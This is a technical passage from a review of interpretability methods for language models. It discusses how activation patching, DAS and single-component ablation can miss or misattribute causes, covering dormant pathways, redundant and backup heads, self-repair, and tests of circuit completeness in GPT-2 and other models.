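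Wang and Veitch (2025) give a more extreme example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, and steering these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Steering 16 random heads in the same way did much less, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were especially important for truthfulness. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, editing the random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones.

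They next edited 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as fine-tuning the entire model to be truthful. If that sample is typical, the same would be true of about 200 heads in the model. A researcher who edited only one of these would see a nearly perfect result and have no reason to suspect that the others would work too.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

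Researchers can also search for a feature by optimising the effect of the intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output in the intended way. This patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along the direction. DAS does not rank directions by variance, so it could find a feature that PCA would miss. However, the researcher still has to specify what the feature should represent.

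Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a search can end at a direction the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

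Suppose the network receives *x* = 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run with *x* = 5. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), respectively. The researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which weights the first two units equally. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit but not in the second, and the patch splits this difference across the two units, adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

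The intervention produces exactly the output that the other input would give, but it does so by switching on the dormant second unit and leaves the third unit unchanged. Because the intervention looks like a complete success, the researcher would list a feature that the network never uses and omit the only one that it does, and nothing in the result would reveal the omission.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They used DAS to find a direction in a middle MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found no significant role for this layer. Patching along the direction reduced the right name's average lead over the other name by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's activations have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions,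 the reduction fell to 13.5%. When they patched the whole layer, the lead grew by 8%.

Makelov and colleagues could find such a direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This suggests that the patch works because of the layer's geometry, not because of anything the layer learned. Alternatively, the layer may contain two real features whose effects normally cancel. The researchers consider this unlikely, but say they cannot conclusively rule it out for any given layer.

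DAS also found a direction in the model's main vector, after the same layer, that passed their checks. Patching along it reduced the lead by 140.7%, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads cannot read. They recommend checking more than the final output and searching in the main vector, because everything the model computes for a token passes through it.

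### The reply and later evidence

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes developers of DAS, disputed these conclusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the third unit of the small network fails the same test even though it carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full change.

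That figure depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1, and rescaling this one to length 1 brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because only one direction in the network affects its output. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine direction keeps. Either way, the test does not detect the misleading direction in this network. It could still work in GPT-2, where many directions in the layer affect the output.

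Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so one component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. The patch also cut the average lead by nearly half, which is a substantial effect. The second experiment, on factual recall, seems open to a stronger objection. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so these directions may not work for other facts.

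Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They agree that the phenomenon will be common in MLP layers, but see it as a fact about how networks represent information. The label matters less when the aim is to list the causes of a model's normal behaviour, because a direction that has an effect only during an intervention does not belong on that list.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested both sides' claims by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change normal behaviour. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which interventions depended on them.

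When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", DAS usually found the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the planted pathway supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. DAS intervened on the main vector in these tests, so searching there does not rule out the problem.

In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen checked whether successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. With standard interventions, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes did. When they barred DAS from the most obvious directions, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. The illusion therefore seems rare for standard interventions on these tasks, but the check can miss most cases. When a planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range, the check caught at most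 2.6% of the misleading successes.

A simpler check would be to measure how far an intervention moves the activations from normal ones. Grant and colleagues show why this distance is hard to interpret. Suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate has a value found in normal activations. Leaving the circle does no harm if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that interventions that succeeded through planted pathways typically produced activations closer to normal than those that succeeded genuinely.

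### Assumptions behind causal claims

Interventions support a causal explanation only under certain assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the main ones for each method and argues that the usual measures of success do not test them.

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumptions left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The output changes | The listed components include every causal pathway, and the patch does not activate a dormant one |
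| Steering with an SAE | Behaviour changes when an entry is active | The dictionary matches the model's own features, and these do not split into simpler ones |
| DAS | The patched model gives the predicted output | The search found a real correspondence and not an artefact of optimisation |
| Probing with ablation | Behaviour changes after ablation | The feature is confined to the ablated units, and ablation removes all of it |

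Lin and Liu use the term "circuit completeness" for the assumption that the listed components include every causal pathway. For SAEs they add "feature completeness", the assumption that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. Researchers need these assumptions to claim that they have found the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, but not to claim that one head contributes to it.

Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. But the two coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which do not show what sections a paper contains. The sample was also not random, so it cannot show how common the omission is in the field. When the coders judged how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on only 57% of the papers.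 In an audit of ten papers, a single coder also searched the main text. None had such a section, but six discussed some of their assumptions.

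## How redundant and backup mechanisms escape interventions

Researchers could ablate every component of a network one at a time and still miss causes, because some components matter only when another is absent. Mueller traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which holds that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Ablation applies this test to a network, and it misses a cause when something else would have produced the same output in that cause's absence.

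### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle. If only one of them had thrown, it would still have broken, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused it to break. This is overdetermination, in which two or more simultaneous causes are each sufficient for the same effect.

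A network can behave in the same way. Suppose a component *B* adds up two inputs but cannot exceed 1:

*B* = min(1, *A*₁ + *A*₂)

Suppose *B* is 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs start at 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves *B* at 1, but setting both to 0 changes *B* to 0. A researcher who ablated the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they fully determine *B*.

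The two inputs can do different jobs. In another of Mueller's examples, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. The two detectors may have almost the same effect on a narrow set of questions, but their effects would differ on more varied ones. Better data can therefore expose some overdetermined causes.

In preemption, one cause produces the effect and stops a backup from doing so. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's has nothing left to hit. Only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but without it Billy's would have. In a network, let *S* be a signal in the input, which *A*₁ copies, and let

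*A*₂ = *S* − *A*₁

*B* = *A*₁ + *A*₂

When *S* is 1, *A*₁ is 1, *A*₂ is 0 and *B* is 1. Ablating the primary cause, *A*₁, makes the backup, *A*₂, rise to 1, so *B* doesn't change. Ablating *A*₂ does nothing because it is already 0. Ablation therefore finds neither cause when the backup compensates fully, as it does here. Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the primary cause and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup compensates only partly.

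A complete list of what causes the model's usual output has to include all overdetermining causes, because they act in the normal run. It can leave out a dormant backup, which contributes nothing to that run. But researchers who want to remove a behaviour need to know about the backup, since it may restore the behaviour.

### The cost of testing combinations

Ablating *A*₁ and *A*₂ together would reveal the overdetermined pair, but researchers don't know in advance which components to combine. A set of 100 components has 4,950 pairs. If three components are each sufficient, the effect survives the removal of any two, so researchers would also have to test the 161,700 triples. If the group can be any size, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

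Finding backups takes fewer tests if researchers already know the primary component, because they can ablate it and then test the others again one at a time. When a behaviour is overdetermined, researchers have no such starting point. Mueller suggests a greedy search through combinations of components as a compromise.

### Causes that leave the output unchanged

Ablation can also miss the steps that lead up to a cause, because counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. In another example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

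Let *A* represent the boulder, *B* = *A* the ducking, and *y* = 1 − *A* + *B* survival. When *A* is 1, removing *B* (setting it to 0) lowers *y* from 1 to 0. Removing *A* also removes *B*, so *y* stays at 1. A search that keeps only components whose removal changes the final output would therefore keep *B* and drop *A*, even though *A* activates *B*.

Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The circuit contained a fourth-layer feature for sequences but no earlier features leading to it. Mueller reran the search, targeting this feature's activation instead of the model's next-word scores. The new circuit showed how the model builds the feature. Detectors for particular numbers feed into detectors for lists of numbers, which feed into detectors for increasing sequences. The circuit also contained features for numbered citations,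 which may only reflect the texts used in the search.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a circuit by how the receiving component combines its inputs. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its inputs are. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. For example, the component *B* = min(1, *A*₁ + *A*₂) is an OR gate, and the paper's toy model uses an equivalent formula.

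Researchers can patch activations in two directions. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, which is similar but calls for a different answer. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and replaces one activation with its value from the normal prompt. Suppose both inputs of a gate are 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

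| Gate | Output with both inputs at 1 | With one at 1 | With both at 0 | Change from noising one input | Change from denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising starts with both inputs at 1 and sets one to 0, while denoising starts with both at 0 and sets one to 1. An OR gate gives the same output with one active input as with two, so noising a single input has no effect. An AND gate gives the same output with one active input as with none, so denoising a single input has no effect. Either procedure detects both inputs of an ADDER gate.

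A greedy search does slightly better because it leaves earlier changes in place. When it noises *A*₁ in an OR gate, the output stays the same, so it discards *A*₁ and leaves it corrupted. When it then noises *A*₂, the gate switches off, so it keeps *A*₂. The search therefore finds only the input it tests last. A method that estimates every effect from gradients in the normal run misses both inputs.

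The preference for small circuits makes the problem worse. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to reproduce the model's behaviour, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size favours circuits that leave out the others.

### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. This needs about twice as much computation as noising alone, but far less than testing combinations would.

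The combined method should find overdetermined causes, but it would still miss a perfectly dormant backup. In the preemption example, *A*₂ is 0 on both the normal and corrupted prompts, so swapping the values changes nothing. Mueller suggests also injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting *A*₂ to 1 in the corrupted run would raise *B* to 1 and reveal the backup. However, the same test would also pick up dormant pathways that the model never uses, like those Makelov and colleagues activated by patching.

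Chen and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the naming task, completing a range of years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), and choosing a pronoun ("Many girls insulted themselves"). They searched for circuits in three ways (greedy, gradient-based, and by learning which connections to keep) and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's answers noticeably more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was greatest for the gradient-based search, which should miss OR gates entirely when it uses only noising.

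The combined circuits, run without the rest of the model, generally reproduced its behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did. They were clearly better only with the gradient-based search. Researchers who tested only faithfulness would therefore often have no reason to prefer the more complete circuit.

The combined method also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the naming task, the combined method reduced the average disagreement by 21.8 connections in the greedy search, 4.7 in the gradient-based search and 89.6 in the learned search. We would expect this if noising picks arbitrarily among the inputs of an OR gate. But in the learned search, the combined result is an average of two separately trained results, and averaging may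 reduce randomness regardless of the gates.

The mix of gates found depended on the search method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. The gradient-based search found far fewer OR connections, and the learned search found mostly ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues give the noising and denoising circuits about the same number of connections, which by itself pushes the AND and OR counts closer together. The counts therefore don't show how common OR gates are in GPT-2. With every search, ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, while AND and OR gates had smaller effects of similar size.

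### Self-repair in language models

Researchers have more evidence of compensation than of overdetermination. After an ablation, later components often change what they contribute, so the output changes less than expected. Researchers first noticed this effect, called self-repair, in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy a name from the prompt if the main heads are disabled.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

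For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. The researchers who first found backup heads had suspected that dropout caused them, but this model was trained without dropout.

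Some of the compensation came from attention layers that contributed more after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score but lowered it less after the ablation.

This weaker opposition does not hide a cause in the way a backup does. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier component removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count the missing 0.7 as self-repair. But 0.3 is a fair measure of the earlier component's overall contribution, because the later component was already subtracting 0.7 before the ablation.

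Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one task. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually incomplete. There was hardly any on some tokens, while on others the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the compensation for a removed attention head comes from normalisation. Before a model computes its output, it divides its main vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head's contribution tends to shrink the vector, so the division amplifies what remains. By a rough measure, this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, without any backup taking over.

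### Backup or standing opposition

Later studies suggest that models compensate for ablations partly through processes that also run normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers in the first two thirds of the network tend to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers was about −0.2. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when it was doubled, and often wrote in the direction of the missing contribution when it was removed. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

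Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already present. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually changed the signal in these neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite verdict. Of 81 directions in later parts of the models, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those worked against the signal. None of the 52 had a threshold below which it stayed inactive.

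The researchers chose these directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the numbers don't show how common such opposition is. A component that responds linearly can also be hard to find. If its contribution is 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the signal's strength and is normally 1, it contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 when the signal is gone, like a dormant backup.

Models may also compensate for removed components through more than one mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context in Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads then contributed more, and heads that suppress copying suppressed it less. Blocking only the removed heads' direct input to these later heads increased the contribution of the suppressing heads but not that of the backup heads, so the two groups seem to respond through different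 routes.

### Searching for backups of known components

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup in an intact model can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component and, like that component, have no effect when ablated alone. No score based on these measurements can then tell the two apart, however precise the measurements are.

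One method for finding backup components ablates each candidate twice, once with the primary components working and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads lowers the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. With 141 other heads to test, the method needs 284 measurements. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

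The results are weaker beyond this well-studied case. In 11 of 12 further tests, on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed at least slightly with a separate measure of how much each head compensates, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a set of primary components to remove, so it cannot expose the backups for a function if a search has missed all of that function's primary components.

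Another approach searches for groups of components. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, ablate sampled sets of heads together and can hold some later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. Ordinary group ablation made the backup name-copying heads in GPT-2 small seem more important than the main ones, with effects of 0.74 and 0.14 respectively. Averaging over many combinations of ablated and fixed heads reversed the order, giving 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the main heads. The method gradually learns which heads are worth including, which avoids testing every set.

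### Whether most contributions simply add up

Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects often add up. Ablating any one of them then makes a measurable difference, so researchers can find each component by ablating it alone.

There is a good deal of evidence that testing components one at a time finds nearly all the causes of a behaviour. ADDER gates had the largest effects in Chen and colleagues' circuits, and self-repair is usually incomplete. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared their search method with exact tests of single heads, across three models and five tasks. On a scale where 1 is best, with a single setting for each model, their method scored 0.65 for how much of the behaviour disappeared without the circuit, and single-head tests scored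 0.64. Both scored 0.59 for how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduced alone. However, these scores give extra weight to small circuits, so they mainly show that single-head tests find the strongest heads and are weak evidence that such tests find nearly all the causes.

Rushing and Nanda make the related argument that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones a search selects. They warn that the search can still misclassify borderline components. Suppose a search keeps every head with a measured effect of at least 0.2, and self-repair hides 70% of each head's effect. A head with a true effect of 3 has a measured effect of 0.9 and is kept, but one with a true effect of 0.5 has a measured effect of only 0.15 and is dropped.

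Whether contributions look additive also depends on the measure. Suppose three heads each add 2 logits to the lead of the right answer over its only competitor. The model gives the right answer a probability of 99.8%, which falls to 98.2% without one head and to 50% without all three. Each head supplies a third of the logit lead but looks almost irrelevant if researchers measure only probability. They can avoid this form of redundancy by measuring logits, but changing the output measure does not remove a similar limit inside the network.

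Some evidence since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the idea that effects simply add up. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that was nearly sufficient to make the model decline a question, but hardly necessary. This asymmetry could come from an OR gate, where any one of several features is enough to produce the behaviour, or from a backup that switches on after the intervention.

Mueller also argues that missing even a few causes could be a problem, because models may encode some kinds of phenomena redundantly more often than others. A search that misses redundant causes would then systematically miss certain kinds of features, much as a search based on variance misses weakly represented ones.

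Chen and colleagues found some support for such a pattern in GPT-2 small's circuit for the naming task. Inputs to the same OR gate nearly always had the same function, such as detecting repetition, while inputs to the same AND gate usually had different functions. If this holds elsewhere, a greedy search would still find a redundant function but miss some of the heads that perform it. A gradient-based search that uses only noising could miss the function altogether.

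Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that models compensated for the loss of heads that copy names, but did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated pattern. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a network's more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Both observations are preliminary, but if McGrath and colleagues are right, ablating one component at a time would tend to underestimate the importance of the components that matter most.

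## How the completeness of a circuit or concept set is measured

Ablating components one at a time can miss causes, so a completeness test has to apply to the proposed set as a whole. The best-known test comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to". They designed the test after discovering that their methods had overlooked a group of attention heads.

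### The naming circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. The right answer is always the name that has appeared only once. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The circuit does roughly this with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

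| Heads | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the repeated name to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
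| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes what a head sends to one chosen destination without changing its other effects. They first looked at the heads that act directly on the output and found three, called name movers, that strongly pushed it towards the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

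Most classes contained several heads, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. The right name's lead fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, heads that had barely mattered before now contributed the most. The negative name movers also reduced the right name's lead by less, and one of them now increased it.

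The researchers limited the list of backup heads to the eight that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another class, a choice they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally and two mostly copy the wrong one.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, which ran normally in all its tests. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together changed the lead to −1.1, so the wrong name now scored higher than the correct one.

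Knowing the circuit helped the researchers predict a weakness. Because the model relies on spotting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence instead mentioned the already repeated name once more. This result supports including the listed heads in the circuit but does not show whether any are missing.

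### Comparing the circuit with the model under damage

Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*S*) the average lead of the right name when only the components in a set *S* work normally. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside *S* with its average over similar prompts that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps general information, such as that the next word should be a name.

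Their measure of faithfulness is the gap

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

which was 0.46. The circuit therefore achieved 87% of the full model's lead.

A circuit can pass this test with only one input of an OR gate. Suppose that *F* is 1 if at least one of two heads, *A*₁ and *A*₂, is working and 0 otherwise, and that the circuit contains only *A*₁. To detect such omissions, the researchers remove the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model, and compare what is left:

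incompleteness score = |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

*C* ∖ *K* means the circuit without the heads in *K*. If *K* contains only *A*₁, the circuit's score drops to 0 while the model's stays at 1, because *A*₂ still works in the model. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, which shows that the circuit is missing a head. By this criterion, a circuit is complete only if the incompleteness score is small for every subset *K* of its heads.

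A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. The researchers therefore chose subsets in three ways:

- They drew heads from the circuit at random.
- They removed a whole class at once, such as all the name movers.
- They ran a greedy search, which built up *K* one head at a time to make the score as large as possible.

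Every score was small for the random subsets and the whole classes, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full lead. (The circuit also achieves 87% of the lead, but this is a coincidence.) Removing certain heads therefore made the circuit and the model behave almost as differently as the intact model and a model with no preference between the names.

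A high score means that the circuit and the model differ, but it does not identify what the circuit lacks. One set from the greedy search contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not interpret such mixed sets and left them for future work.

The greedy search was fairly limited. The researchers ran it ten times, and at each step it considered ten randomly chosen heads. According to the published pseudocode, it then picked the head whose removal changed the circuit's own performance most, which is not always the head that widens the gap between circuit and model. A more thorough search might have found a score above 3.09. The highest score in any sample is a lower bound on the true maximum, so without a formal proof, a good result means only that nobody has yet found a subset on which the circuit fails.

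The easier tests were still useful for comparing circuits. The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Tests with random subsets and whole classes showed that it was less complete. The greedy search found similarly large scores for both circuits, so neither was complete, but the search did not show which was more complete.

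Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, object that testing subsets takes a lot of computation and that it is unclear which subsets to test. There is also pressure to keep circuits small, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that a circuit cannot always be faithful, complete and minimal at once. Wang and colleagues eased this conflict by counting a head as necessary if removing it matters once some other heads have been removed. All 26 heads met that standard, although removing some of them changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value.

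### Removing the circuit

A test that takes less computation is to remove the whole circuit and measure the accuracy of the rest of the model. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer this test because they consider sampled subsets unreliable. If accuracy falls to chance, they call the circuit functionally complete. This amounts to computing the incompleteness score for a single subset, where *K* is the entire circuit.

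The test detects simple redundancy. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ can each do the task and the circuit contains only *A*₁, the rest of the model still succeeds. But the test can miss a component that depends on something in the circuit. Suppose that a network gives the right answer if

*A*₁ AND (*A*₂ OR *A*₃)

The circuit {*A*₁, *A*₂} works alone. Removing it leaves only *A*₃, which does nothing without *A*₁, so the circuit passes both the faithfulness test and the removal test even though it omits *A*₃. Removing only *A*₂ would reveal the omission, because the model would still work but the circuit would not.

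The naming circuit seems to have this structure. The name movers and their backups can replace one another, but both need the S-inhibition heads to indicate which name to copy. When Wang and colleagues removed the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit, the lead fell to 0.24, even though all the name movers and backups remained. A circuit without backups could therefore pass the removal test.

The rest of the model can fail at a task even when the circuit alone also fails. Yu and colleagues tested a circuit for the naming task that they had found with ACDC, an automated method based on patching. The circuit alone was right 51.6% of the time, and the model without it was right 50.6%. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so neither part could do the task without the other.

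Their own method learns which weights and connections to keep. Its circuit for the same task used about 2% of the connections and was right on every test prompt, while the rest of the model was right 49.2% of the time. However, the method trains the circuit so that the rest of the model performs at chance. The results on test prompts show that this training generalises, but the circuit could still omit a component like *A*₃.

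The result also depends on the type of ablation. Yu and colleagues set removed parts to zero, arguing that replacing them with averages (mean ablation) keeps too much information. On the naming task, the signals passing between components after mean ablation had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the originals. This is weak evidence for their argument, because two vectors can be very similar overall but differ in the small part that identifies the name.

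Hanna and colleagues warn that setting activations to zero can take a model outside its normal range and break it, even if the ablated parts are unimportant. In a faithfulness test, this damage makes a circuit look worse than it is. In a removal test, it makes the circuit look more complete, because the rest of the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

### When a circuit outperforms the model

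Gao and Gao's circuit for learning from examples shows another way a list can be incomplete. They tested it in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, by keeping only the listed heads at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. The model processed the rest of the prompt normally, so the test covers how it reads its examples but not how it stores them.

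They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The table gives the margins derived from their results for two kinds of label: symbols such as "foo" and "bar", and rarer strings such as "zorp" and "quil".

| Heads kept at the last token | Margin, symbols | Margin, rare strings |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 listed heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
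| 189 listed heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. By these figures, the heads keep 59% for rare strings and 49% for symbols. When the researchers used average outputs as replacements, the shares were 77% and 60%. Keeping 79 random heads did about as badly as keeping none.

Much of the 79 heads' shortfall comes from the early layers, and testing heads one at a time could not identify this part. Of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers, 636 each changed the margin by less than 0.02. Yet removing all the unlisted heads in those layers lowered the margin by 0.16 for symbols and 0.29 for rare strings, more than half of the shortfall in each case. Adding the four early heads with the largest effects did not eliminate the shortfall. Gao and Gao treat the early-layer activity as input to the circuit, not as part of it.

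Gao and Gao found the other 110 heads by testing prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". With all 189 heads, the margin was more than twice that of the intact model. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

But if a circuit outperforms the model, something outside the circuit must be lowering the model's performance. Removing the unlisted heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 for symbols and 0.99 for rare strings, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. The list already includes about two dozen "brake" heads, which oppose the label that came last, but it evidently leaves out others that also suppress the answer. It may include nearly all the heads that promote the right label, but it does not include everything that determines the margin.

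The 189 heads match the model less well than the 79 do on the faithfulness measure in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their margin differs from the intact model's by 0.89 for symbols and 1.26 for rare strings, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the 79 heads. Keeping no heads gives smaller gaps than keeping the 189, at 0.69 and 0.95. A researcher who counted any result above 100% as a success would overlook the 189 heads' poorer match.

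Overshooting can result from how researchers select components. In one screen, Gao and Gao added 73 heads to the list by looking for heads whose removal lowered the margin, so they would tend to miss heads that suppress it. Hanna and colleagues select connections by the absolute size of their effect, so that they include those with negative effects as well as positive ones. They note that selecting only positive effects would produce circuits that perform better but omit important suppressive parts.

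Hanna and colleagues warn that one of their own circuits fully matches the model's performance but may lack important attention heads that work against the right answer. The task was to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. A gradient-based search found the circuit, which contains 2,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. Circuits chosen by measuring the effect of patching each connection did not perform as well.

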